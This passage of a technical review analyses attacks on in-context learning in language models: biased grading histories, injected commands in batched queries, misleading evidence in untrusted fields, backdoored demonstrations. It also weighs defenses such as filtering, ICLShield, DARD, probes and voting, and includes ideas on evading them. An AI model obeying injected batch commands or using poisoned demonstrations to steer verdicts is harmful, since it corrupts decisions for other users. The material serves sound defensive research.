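In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues gave language models prompts containing example problems without solutions. Lampinen and colleagues report that this can improve performance substantially. One explanation is that the training data included similar problems, so the examples only had to cue a skill the models already had. Under this explanation, solutions would be necessary only for a new task. Lampinen and colleagues also consider it possible that unlabeled problems can convey an unfamiliar task if the training data left few plausible rules for such inputs.

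The problems can cue a skill by indicating which task is coming, without showing where the boundary between classes lies. This result is therefore weak evidence that unlabeled inputs can move that boundary.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, studied how examples in the prompt affect GPT-4's recall of memorized text. They cut texts from public datasets in two and asked the model to supply the second part, counting exact and near-exact completions as memorized. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the texts, depending on the dataset. With 100 or 200 completed examples and their class labels, it reproduced 24% to 75%. By removing parts of the prompt, they found that the example texts contributed more to this increase than the labels did.

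Each example still included its second part, which is the answer in a completion task. The classification scores came from separate prompts with ordinary labels. The experiment therefore shows that text without class labels can affect what GPT-4 retrieves from its training data, but it does not show that such text can change a classification.

### Earlier items that carry verdicts

To save money, some services grade many items in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the earlier items affect later verdicts. Twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the answers were "no". With ten repetitions of each condition, the experiment took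 84,088 calls.

The earlier items came with correct verdicts, so they were demonstrations rather than unlabeled inputs. A one-sided history of verdicts resembles an attack that selects correctly labeled examples mostly from one class.

With a history, the model's most common answer differed from its answer without one in 15.3% of cases. The average bias score, which measures the change in an answer's probability, was 5.4 percentage points in size. It was 13.5 points for items on which a model's answers had been clearly divided without a history, and 4.1 points for items on which it had always given the same answer. About 7% of responses could not be read as yes or no. If all of them had gone against the effect, the standardized effect size would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.025.

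The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit defines the bias score as the change in probability of the history's majority answer, or of "no" after a balanced history. The average score was −11.3 points after mostly "no" answers, +5.3 after mostly "yes" answers and −10.1 after a balanced history. By this definition, all three kinds of history made "yes" more likely, but Temkit interprets the negative scores as shifts toward "no".

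Other results in the paper favor the definition. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 0.13 when it judged code without a history, and a higher probability after either kind of one-sided history. Its bias score after a balanced history was −30 points, which can't be a fall in the probability of "Yes" from that baseline, because the probability could fall by at most 13 points. An attacker who wants a particular label has to know which way a history will shift the answer, so the flip rate alone doesn't show that a one-sided history is useful for steering.

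The average score did not grow between 5 and 50 exchanges, although in a follow-up Llama 3.2 3B did shift further after 50. Temkit also concludes that five "no"-heavy exchanges have the same effect wherever they appear among 50. The scores for the three placements ranged from −36 to −39 points, averaged over GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. But the other 45 exchanges were balanced, and the same two models averaged about −38 with 50 balanced exchanges alone, so the five "no"-heavy exchanges may have added nothing.

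Temkit also replaced the history with 50 factual question-and-answer pairs, such as one on the capital of France. The score was −5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and −18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Text unrelated to the task can evidently change a small model's verdicts, so an experiment on hostile inputs needs a control for this effect.

### Other items in the same batch

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, come closer to testing unlabeled inputs. They put 25 items in each prompt and had the model write a verdict for every item in order. Reassigning the same 2,000 items to different random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers in five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than changed when they renamed the item keys or reworded the instruction. Four models with 14 to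 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the batches changed.

For example, Qwen3-4B graded one student's answer as correct with probability 0.97 when the answer was alone in the prompt. It graded the same answer as partially correct in one batch and as correct in another, both times with probability 1.00. Overall agreement with human labels hardly changed despite such reversals.

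A small influence on a model's scores can change many decisions. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, half of them lie above the cut-off, and a change of context accounts for a share $D$ of their variance. The share of decisions that change is then

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-D)$$

which is 4.5% for $D = 0.01$ and 14.4% for $D = 0.1$. Most of these decisions are near the cut-off. On star ratings, an easier task, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

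The items enter the prompt without labels, but by the time the model judges the twelfth item, it has already written 11 verdicts, which can act like labels on the earlier items. Xie and Alanwar therefore changed the texts and the verdicts separately. Substituting texts from another batch changed 9% to 26% of decisions, and substituting verdicts changed 7% to 23%.

The first item in a batch best isolates the effect of unlabeled neighbors, because the model judges it before writing any other verdict. Reordering the other 24 items changed 4.0% of decisions in this position, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the later positions tested. Some of the 4.0% may be numerical noise, and reordering texts is a weaker change than replacing them. Still, these results suggest that unlabeled neighbors have some effect on their own and that the model's earlier verdicts add to it.

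These batches were random, so they don't show how far an attacker could push a decision in a chosen direction. Most of the variation came from order and position, and a user who submits one text to a shared batch may control neither. But a random batch usually mixes the classes, while an attacker could submit texts from only one class.

Earlier work used one-sided inputs. According to Xie and Alanwar, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed either relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed document and found a contrast effect. Temkit says the same work showed that high-quality documents made the model judge later ones more strictly. But the model had already judged the earlier documents, so those verdicts could again have contributed to the effect.

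Irrelevant unlabeled material can also change a model's answers. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested decision models that choose among fixed options using text and images. Irrelevant background lowered the accuracy of every model. On average, 11.6% of answers flipped with one background item, 10.8% with two and 11.1% with four. If the models had been learning about the classes from this material, more of it should have had a larger effect.

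### Hostile text that commands or argues

Experiments with attackers have produced much larger effects, but through commands or misleading content. The hostile queries in Yue and Yao's batch attack contained instructions, such as to subtract 1 from every answer. Doubling the batch from five queries to ten halved the hostile query's share but lowered the attack's average success only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.9% for GPT-4o and from 62.8% to 58.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. An attack that worked by moving class means should weaken as honest inputs dilute it, whereas a command applies to the whole batch whatever its size.

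More accurate models were generally easier to attack, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Commands worked best in the first query of a batch, where success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was up to 27 points higher than in the middle. Neither pattern is evidence of how these models would respond to a batch of ordinary reviews.

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving commands. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models such as Jev, a commercial system that assigns probabilities to fixed options without generating text. The attacker controls one untrusted field of the input, such as a support ticket or a tool's output, and adds misleading evidence to it. This evidence might claim that a record is incomplete, cite a review that never took place or imitate system metadata. They developed the attack on 50 practice tasks per benchmark, then used it on new tasks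 without trial and error. Against the newest version of Jev, the attack's success rate averaged 72.0% across four benchmarks.

They also varied the kind of text the attacker adds. The table gives success rates against Jev, in percent, on a general test of decision models and on R-Judge, a test of whether an agent's actions are risky.

| Text added to the untrusted field | General decisions | R-Judge |
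|---|---|---|
| Natural text without the misleading devices | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Explicit commands | 39.0 | 43.1 |
| Misleading evidence, without lessons from practice tasks | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Misleading evidence, with those lessons | 70.5 | 65.1 |

The text most like an ordinary unlabeled input did the least harm. On the two tests, the full attack changed only 4.0% and 2.1% of the decisions made by Qwen-3.8-flash, a model that generates text. High success rates against Jev therefore don't show that the attack works as well on language models in general.

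It is unclear how well injected commands work against Jev. In *FlipJev* (2026), common injected commands changed none of Jev's correct decisions, but Wang and colleagues report success rates of 22.0% and 24.6% for a fixed injection on the two tests in the table. *FlipJev* attacked only decisions that Jev had made confidently, which may explain part of the difference.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added innocent-looking background sentences that fit the question and left its correct answer unchanged. One sentence about future generations, added to a question on climate ethics, moved Jev from the right answer with probability 0.97 to a wrong one with probability 0.54. With up to 64 attempts per decision, the attack switched 61.4% to 73.2% of four systems' correct decisions to a wrong option chosen in advance. Human annotators judged 91.6% of a sample of successful additions to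 be natural and free of evidence that would change the answer.

A single neutral sentence, written without knowledge of the target option, redirected only 2.2% to 8.4% of decisions. But the search made 64 attempts, so its control should also have 64. If every neutral sentence had an independent 2.2% chance of redirecting Jev, trying 64 of them would redirect 76% of its decisions. The real figure is probably much lower, because some decisions are so hard to change that no number of neutral sentences would redirect them. Even so, comparing the search with a single neutral sentence greatly overstates how much the search contributed.

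In *JevOut* and *S1-EC*, the added sentences are also part of the input that the model is judging, so these are attacks on the query. Both show that an attacker who can't give commands may still succeed, but neither tests whether a group of separate, ordinary texts can change the rule a model uses to classify something else.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Such a test could use film reviews that people have rated from strongly unfavorable to strongly favorable. Every prompt would contain the same eight demonstrations in the same order, four from each class, followed by 16 unlabeled reviews and one query. The model would label only the query, so that its labels for the other reviews couldn't serve as demonstrations. In the attacked prompts, all 16 reviews would come from the favorable side of the boundary. In the control prompts, they would be drawn at random from both sides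 and matched in length. Other prompts would replace the reviews with unrelated text or leave them out, to separate the effect of the reviews from that of a longer prompt.

A flip rate would be a poor outcome measure because it mixes steering with random disturbance. A better method is to test queries across the whole range of ratings $s$ and fit

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Positive})}{p(\text{Negative})} = a + b\,s$$

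The boundary is where the two labels are equally likely, at $s = -a/b$. If the control gives $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, its boundary is 0. An attack that raises $a$ to 0.5 moves the boundary to −0.25, so the model labels some mildly unfavorable reviews as positive. If $b$ falls to 1 while $a$ stays at 0, the model becomes less certain, but the attacker hasn't steered it because the boundary is still 0.

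One version of the attacked prompts should include mildly favorable reviews (less favorable than the positive demonstrations), and another should include extremely favorable ones (more favorable than those demonstrations), because possible mechanisms would produce different results. The table gives the expected movement relative to the random control.

| What the model does with the unlabeled reviews | Mildly favorable reviews | Extremely favorable reviews |
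|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | No movement | No movement |
| Updates the class means, as in expectation-maximization | Boundary falls | Boundary rises |
| Copies the tone of nearby text | Boundary falls | Boundary falls |
| Judges the query by comparison with them | Boundary rises | Boundary rises |

The prediction in the second row follows from the number-line example, where unlabeled inputs at 0.4 lowered the boundary and inputs at 2 raised it. It assumes that the model makes definite guesses about the missing labels. Repeating the test with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" would check whether favorable reviews simply make the word "Positive" more likely.

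The experiment would need many different draws of reviews. If the boundary varied between random contexts with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 contexts in each condition would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference, small enough to detect a shift of 0.1. Once the average effect was known, an attacker could search for the most damaging reviews in a second stage, with an equally long search through random sets as the control.

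## Defenses and how they were tested

A defender can clean up the context, add trusted examples to it, change how software retrieves examples, train the model differently, or keep different users' inputs apart. Most published tests use an attack that predates the defense, so they measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

### Filtering and rewriting text

ONION deletes a word if removing it makes the text much more predictable to a language model, which should catch typing errors and stray tokens. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, which may destroy a trigger. SCPD paraphrases texts into a fixed sentence structure.

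Zhao and colleagues tested all three defenses against ICLAttack, their backdoor attack that uses correctly labeled demonstrations. They also tested adding clean demonstrations and adding an instruction meant to counteract bias. The table gives averages, in percent, for SST-2 over five OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters.

| Defense | Sentence trigger: clean accuracy | Sentence trigger: attack success | Template trigger: clean accuracy | Template trigger: attack success |
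|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| ONION | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 98.2 |
| Back-translation | 88.6 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 83.5 |
| SCPD | 79.1 | 67.7 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Added clean demonstrations | 92.0 | 83.7 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Added instruction | 90.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 93.5 |

ONION lowered the sentence trigger's average attack success only because of OPT-30B, where the rate fell from 85.2% to 44.7%. The average over the other four models rose slightly. The trigger is a fluent sentence, so no single word stands out for ONION to remove, and back-translation preserves the sentence's meaning. SCPD reduced attack success the most but more than doubled the error rate on clean queries.

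Filters may work better against the nonsensical suffixes of the hijacking attack, but the results vary by model. The ONION filter raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 19.0% under attack to 67.4%, but left Llama 3.1 8B's at about 8%. Zhou and colleagues found that their suffixes made prompts only slightly less predictable, a much smaller effect than that of character edits. A threshold strict enough to catch the suffixes would probably also delete many harmless words.

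### Adding trusted demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues also added a few clean demonstrations, for example two, to prompts with four corrupted ones. The table gives percent accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews under an attack that tries to make every answer positive. Its last column comes from their separate results for prompts whose only demonstrations were two clean ones.

| Model | Four clean | Four corrupted | Clean ones added before | Clean ones added after | Two clean alone |
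|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 87.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 86.0 |

Adding clean demonstrations helped, but using only two clean demonstrations worked better for every model. The same was true on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The defense requires trusted examples, and a service that has them could discard the untrusted ones. Mixing the two makes sense only if the untrusted examples add something useful, such as coverage of rare cases. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the extra demonstrations affect an unattacked prompt.

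The best position for the clean examples also depends on the task. Placing them first worked better for most of the sentiment classifiers. Placing them last worked far better in a test where corrupted demonstrations pushed chatbots to answer harmful requests. With four corrupted demonstrations, Vicuna-7B complied with 97.2% of requests without clean examples, 86.0% with clean examples first, and 4.3% with clean examples last.

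### Choosing the trusted demonstrations

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, choose the added examples instead of drawing them at random. They assume that a poisoned context leads the model to mix two rules, the intended task and the backdoor. If $\rho$ is the weight of the task rule divided by that of the backdoor rule, given the context, their bound is

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

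The ratio $\rho$ depends on the model's prior and on how well each rule predicts the labels in the context:

$$\rho \propto \frac{P(\text{task})}{P(\text{backdoor})} \cdot a^m \cdot b^n$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. For a poisoned example, $a$ is the probability of its label under the task rule divided by that label's probability under the backdoor rule, and $b$ is the same ratio for a clean example.

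Suppose the prior favors neither rule and the context has five poisoned examples. If each label has probability 0.8 under the task rule and 1 under the backdoor rule, $\rho$ is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, and the bound is 75%. Adding six examples whose labels each have probability 0.9 under the task rule and 0.6 under the backdoor rule raises $\rho$ to about 3.7 and lowers the bound to 21%.

Most clean reviews would not help this much. The two rules differ only on texts that contain the trigger, so they predict the label of an ordinary review equally well, and $b$ is 1. A useful example has to resemble the trigger and have a label other than the attacker's target.

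ICLShield takes half of its examples from a clean dataset by picking those whose embeddings are closest to that of the whole poisoned context, since the defender doesn't know the trigger. The other half are the examples whose correct labels the model predicts most confidently when given that context. Neither criterion requires an example to have a label other than the attacker's target. If the poisoned demonstrations are all negative reviews, the closest clean examples may be negative too, and would do little to contradict the backdoor.

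A defender could not check the bound's guarantee, because nobody can measure $\rho$ directly in a language model. The proof also assumes that the weights of the two rules are independent, although in a mixture they have to add up to 1.

The table shows ICLShield's results against ICLAttack, in percent, before and after the defense.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
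| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 91.3 → 86.3 | 99.8 → 30.4 |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 87.6 → 68.6 | 100.0 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 94.7 → 94.4 | 47.6 → 17.2 |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 98.4 → 98.3 | 7.2 → 3.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, AG News | 69.3 → 58.6 | 94.8 → 15.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, AG News | 69.1 → 51.9 | 20.4 → 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, AG News | 89.5 → 88.9 | 11.8 → 2.3 |

ICLShield works much better than the clean demonstrations that Zhao and colleagues added, which lowered attack success on OPT-6.7B only from 99.8% to 99.2%. But it can reduce clean accuracy, which fell on AG News by an average of 12 points across the four GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models. On GPT-4o, the attack had little success even without the defense.

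It's unclear how much the selection contributes. On GPT-Neo 1.3B with SST-2, attack success was 92.2% without a defense, 43.9% with selection by similarity, 38.5% with selection by confidence and 36.0% with both. Under the two-rule account, similarity should work better than confidence, but it did slightly worse. Ren and colleagues report a gap of 9.2% between ICLShield and random clean examples in one comparison, and further reductions of 18% to 51% in another.

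They also tested ICLShield against BadChain, which plants a false step in demonstrations with worked reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the share of responses containing the false step fell from 86.3% to 14.9% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% for Llama 3 8B. They do not report clean accuracy for this test.

### Retrieving similar examples

Retrieval is mainly a way to improve accuracy, but it also affects a classifier's robustness. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared eight random demonstrations with eight retrieved ones, using Llama 2 7B on six datasets. They define attack success as the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes.

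With Instructor, one of three retrieval methods, average clean accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.6%, and the average success rate of three attacks that edit the query fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Similar, correctly labeled examples probably help the model recognize what a misspelled or reworded query means.

When advICL edited the demonstrations, however, retrieval raised attack success from 24.1% to between 27.7% and 31.5%, depending on the retrieval method. This may be because the model relies more on demonstrations that closely match the query. For attacks that swapped labels, retrieval raised success from 88.8% to between 88.9% and 91.2% in one version and lowered it from 59.8% to between 53.0% and 56.4% in another.

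Yu and colleagues also tested a classifier that combines the model's answer with the labels of the nearest stored examples. It measures how close two examples are by comparing the next-token probabilities they produce. The advICL attack removed 77.2% of the classifier's accuracy. Small edits can change which stored examples are nearest, so using their labels doesn't protect the classifier from an attacker who can make such edits.

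The only test that contaminated the retrieval pool replaced half of it with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 4.8% to 6.4% of its clean value with retrieval and by 4.0% without it. Planting near-copies of likely queries would be a much harder test.

Yu and colleagues' own defense, DARD, adds attacked examples to the pool. They edited training examples with the three query attacks, kept 16,206 edits that had fooled the model, and stored them with their correct labels. The retriever could then find a similar misspelled example for a misspelled query. Without a limit of one version of each example per prompt, variants of the same text crowded out other examples and lowered accuracy.

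DARD was tested on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The reported overall improvement of about 15 points is a comparison between different retrieval methods, while the table compares each method's RTE results with and without DARD.

| Retrieval method | Clean accuracy | Attack success, edited queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 71.5 → 74.4 | 74.1 → 63.0 |
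| SBERT, which compares embeddings | 72.2 → 72.2 | 88.2 → 58.5 |
| Instructor, which also compares embeddings | 73.3 → 71.3 | 82.5 → 71.7 |

With SBERT, accuracy under attack rises from about 9% to 30%, still worse than guessing between two labels. The same attacks were used to build and test the defense, so its effect on other kinds of edits is unknown. Yu and colleagues did not test it against edited demonstrations.

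### Training the model to resist attacks

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on attacked RTE examples as a comparison for DARD. With random demonstrations, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.2%, and attack success on edited queries fell from 85.3% to 60.5%. The 60.5% average may be wrong, because one of the three values behind it is 77.22%, identical to the clean accuracy.

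This training also used edited queries, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist corrupted demonstrations. Kumano's proofs have the same limitation. Anwar and colleagues did train against corrupted demonstrations, but only in small regression models.

Adversarial pretraining would have to cover several kinds of prompt corruption, because training against one kind gave Anwar and colleagues' models only modest protection against another. A language model would also need training on misleading selections of demonstrations and unlabeled texts, and it might learn to ignore demonstrations altogether. That would stop the attacks but make in-context learning useless for new tasks. Experimenters would therefore need to measure accuracy on uncorrupted prompts for tasks with unfamiliar labels, which a model can't learn without the demonstrations.

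### Keeping users' inputs apart

Yue and Yao tested two defenses for batches in which one user's query contains a command aimed at the other queries. The first, an instruction to treat every query independently, lowered average attack success from 92.5% to 46.2% for GPT-4o and from 69.8% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 62.8% to 57.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Yue and Yao then gave the attacker a hand-written sentence telling the model to ignore the defense. Attack success returned to 80.9% for GPT-4o and 61.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 1.7%. Without this second test, the defense would have appeared to halve GPT-4o's vulnerability. They don't report how the defense affects accuracy on batches without an attack.

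Their second defense is a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's last-layer vector at the end of the prompt to predict whether the batch contains an attack. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 94.3% accurate when trained on the same commands it was tested on and 92.1% when trained on different ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, the paper reports 98.1% and 93.2%. The 93.2% figure is doubtful because the four results it summarizes are identical to Qwen's results for commands used in training, which average 94.3%.

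The service would process flagged batches one query at a time, so a false alarm uses extra computation but doesn't deny anyone an answer. Suppose the shared demonstrations take 1,000 tokens and each of five queries takes 50. A batch then takes 1,250 input tokens, and five separate calls take 5,250. If the probe wrongly flags 8% of clean batches, the average for a clean batch rises to about 1,670 tokens. An attacker could still look for commands that the probe misses, and Yue and Yao did not test this kind of attack.

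Processing every query separately would prevent one user's query from affecting another's through the batch, whether the query contained a command or an ordinary review. It would use about four times as many input tokens in this example, although a service could avoid much of the added computation by reusing its work on the shared demonstrations. Yue and Yao propose separate processing only for flagged batches and did not measure its effect. It does not protect against poisoned demonstrations, because they appear in every call.

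### Altering the context of tabular models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests a defense that changes only the context rows. The defense splits the context into parts and treats one part as queries. It alters the rows in that part to fool the model, which uses the other parts as context, and then puts them back with their correct labels. It repeats this with other parts, so the final context contains the kinds of rows an attacker might submit.

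On LCLD, a set of loan applications, the defense raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Fine-tuning the model's weights on attacked rows helped less. The attacker could see the model's weights and context, and could make larger changes than those used to build the defense. This is a demanding test, but it covers only edited queries and assumes nobody has poisoned the context.

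The accuracy figures count only rows whose true label is positive. A model that answered "positive" every time would score 100%, so part of the gain could come from predicting that label more often. STG, an adversarially trained conventional network, scored 81.5% on LCLD under attack, more than the 66.0% that an ordinary version scored on clean data, which suggests such a shift. Reporting accuracy on negative rows as well would make the test more informative.

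The only evidence on defending against corrupted rows is indirect. In Alparslan's attack, correctly labeled duplicates protected their targets from single mislabeled copies. Trusted rows close to likely queries might therefore help, but a defender seldom knows the queries in advance.

### Attacks that contain no false or suspicious text

None of the experiments above tested an attacker who only selects correct examples or adds ordinary unlabeled ones. The last two columns of the table are therefore inferences from how each defense works.

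| Defense | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? | Correct but misleading selections | Ordinary unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filters and paraphrasing | No | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| Added clean demonstrations, including ICLShield | No | Could dilute them | Might help by adding labeled evidence |
| DARD | Not against poisoned demonstrations | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
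| Instruction to treat queries independently | Yes, with commands | No | Uncertain |
| Probe for attacked batches | No | No | Unlikely, since it learned to detect commands |
| One query per call | No | No | Blocks those from other users' queries |
| Altered context for tabular models | Yes, with edited queries | Uncertain | No |

An attacker who knew that the defender adds clean demonstrations could optimize the suffixes with random clean examples already in the prompt. Against ICLShield, the attacker could word the poisoned demonstrations so that the closest clean examples all carry the target label. Neither attack would need a new kind of access, so the published success rates under these defenses are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

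### Voting over separate groups of demonstrations

A defender can divide the demonstrations into groups, ask the model to classify the query once with each group, and take the most common answer. This vote can provide a guarantee even against an attacker who knows how it works. Blum and colleagues' proof for attackers with a limited budget relies on the same kind of vote.

Suppose nine groups vote 7 to 2 for Positive. Corrupting a group can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. After two corrupted groups the vote is at worst 5 to 4, so Positive still wins. After three it could be 4 to 5. In general, if the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the answer can't change as long as the number of corrupted groups $r$ satisfies

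$$2r < v_1 - v_2$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the groups, so it covers false labels, optimized suffixes, and correct but misleading examples. It also covers unlabeled inputs if each one enters only one group. The guarantee protects the answer the clean groups would have given, which may be wrong.

If each group were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least seven would be right on 74% of queries. This figure is only illustrative, because real groups share a model and would tend to make the same mistakes. On easy tasks, small groups may be nearly as accurate as larger ones. In Zhou and colleagues' clean SST-2 results for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 90.4% with two demonstrations and 89.2% with eight. The defender must run the model nine times, though each prompt is shorter.

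Each planted example must also affect only one group. If software retrieves the 18 most similar examples and assigns them to groups by rank, a planted example at the top pushes all the others down one place and can change every group. It is safer to first assign every item in the pool to a permanent group, for example by a fixed function of its text, and then retrieve two examples from each group. A planted item can then displace examples only within its own group.

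The guarantee fails if the attacker can reach most of the groups. Even when all nine groups vote the same way, it holds for at most four corrupted groups, and ICLAttack poisons four to six demonstrations. The suffix attack alters every demonstration, so it would corrupt all nine groups. A curator who chooses the whole pool could also corrupt all nine, using only correct examples.

Voting is better suited to defending against an attacker who contributes a few items to a large pool. If the defender puts everything from one contributor into the same group, that person controls at most one vote, however many items they add. An attacker with several accounts could control more votes, so the guarantee would depend on how reliably the service can identify its contributors. None of the defense studies discussed here tested such a vote, and Yu and colleagues leave certified robustness to future work.

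## Tests of whether language models learn as the theory says

The voting guarantee holds for any classifier, however it learns. Most other guarantees assume that the learner has particular properties, such as fitting every example or ignoring the order of the examples. Experimenters can test a language model for each property separately. If the model lacks a property, the guarantee that relies on it does not apply, and an attacker may gain or lose an option.

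### Whether error falls as examples are added

Given enough random examples, a PAC learner must come as close as desired to the lowest possible error. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, adapted this definition to language models. Pretraining fixes the weights, and the same frozen model must then handle every task in a family from demonstrations alone. For each task, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

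$$\text{error of } f_C - \text{lowest possible error} \le \varepsilon$$

The learning is efficient if the necessary numbers of pretraining texts and demonstrations grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Wies and colleagues prove that this is possible when the pretraining text mixes tasks without marking which text belongs to which. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the true task, so the relative probability of any other task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The model therefore identifies a task it learned in pretraining. It is an open question whether the result extends to tasks absent from pretraining.

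The proof assumes that pretraining has captured the next-token probabilities accurately and that no task is too rare in the mixture. Every token must always have a probability above some constant $c_2$, and texts on either side of a line break must be nearly independent. The tasks must also be easy to tell apart. On average, the log-probability of an example under its own task must exceed its log-probability under any other task by more than

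$$8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$$

where $c_1$ is at most 1 and equals 1 when neighboring texts are fully independent.

This last condition excludes the case that matters most for label flipping. Suppose two tasks use the same film reviews but give them opposite labels. Only the label token distinguishes the tasks, and its probability is never below $c_2$, so the average difference can't exceed $\log(1/c_2)$, which is at most an eighth of what the proof requires. The tasks in the theorem must therefore differ in their texts, and the texts are enough to identify them. This is why the result still holds when the demonstrations' labels are randomly flipped, although flipped labels do change the answers of real language models.

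Accuracy tends to rise with more demonstrations but can level off early. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat on six classification datasets with up to 30 demonstrations. Going from one demonstration to ten raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83% to 89% on AG News and from 58% to 70% on SemEval-2019, a four-label sentiment dataset. Going from ten to 30 changed its accuracy by at most four points on any dataset. This leveling off doesn't contradict the theorem, because the lowest possible error on these datasets is unknown. The demonstrations were also the training examples most similar to each query, so each added one was less similar to the query than those before it.

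De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, likewise found that with more examples, accuracy improved and depended less on the model and prompt style. Accuracy still varied between formally similar tasks, which a general-purpose learner should handle about equally well.

Pretraining can also put a limit on what demonstrations achieve. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, trained a single attention head with two adjustable parameters to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. They prove that with $N$ correctly labeled demonstrations its error is, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

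$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\min(m, n)}$$

where $m$ is the number of pretraining tasks and $n$ the number of examples in each. With 4,096 demonstrations, a near-worst-case measure of the error was 0.160 after pretraining on 64 tasks of 64 examples, and 0.027 after 512 tasks of 512. More demonstrations would not remove the second term. A defender who lengthens a clean context can't count on the error continuing to fall.

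### Inputs unlike those in training

A learner such as ordinary least squares can recover a noiseless linear rule in ten dimensions exactly from ten linearly independent examples, wherever the inputs lie. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether small GPT-2-style transformers behave this way. They trained the models on linear regression with inputs centered at zero, then moved the center of the inputs in new prompts without changing how the labels were computed.

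On ordinary prompts, the transformers came close to least squares. They did worse when every input coordinate shifted by 2, and they no longer learned from the context when every coordinate shifted by 4. The norm of a typical input was about 3 in training, 7 after the smaller shift and 13 after the larger one. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not predict which models would do better on shifted ones.

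An attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing unusual but correctly labeled demonstrations. Least squares would still recover the right rule from them, but the model might not. The experiments shifted the query along with the demonstrations, so they don't measure the effect of a few unusual demonstrations in an otherwise normal prompt. De Wynter also reports that models are sensitive to changes in the distribution of examples, especially when prompts ask for chain-of-thought reasoning.

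An abstract learner would find a pattern equally easy whatever symbols it contained. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes with copies saved throughout training. The models could continue patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorized. They did worse when the tokens were rare in ordinary text, so they were not applying a rule that works equally well on any symbol. Backdoor triggers made of common words may therefore work better than triggers made of rare ones, and they would also be harder to notice.

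### Whether order matters

If demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution, their order carries no information. In the regression task, the best possible prediction for a query $x_q$ is

$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top \left(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

when the hidden rule has independent standard normal coefficients and the labels have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Both sums stay the same in any order.

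Language models don't have this property, as the experiments on reordered demonstrations showed. In most models, the vectors computed for a demonstration can depend on earlier text but not on later text, so the last demonstration's vectors can depend on all the other demonstrations and the first's on none of them. Training may reduce this imbalance, but the architecture doesn't remove it.

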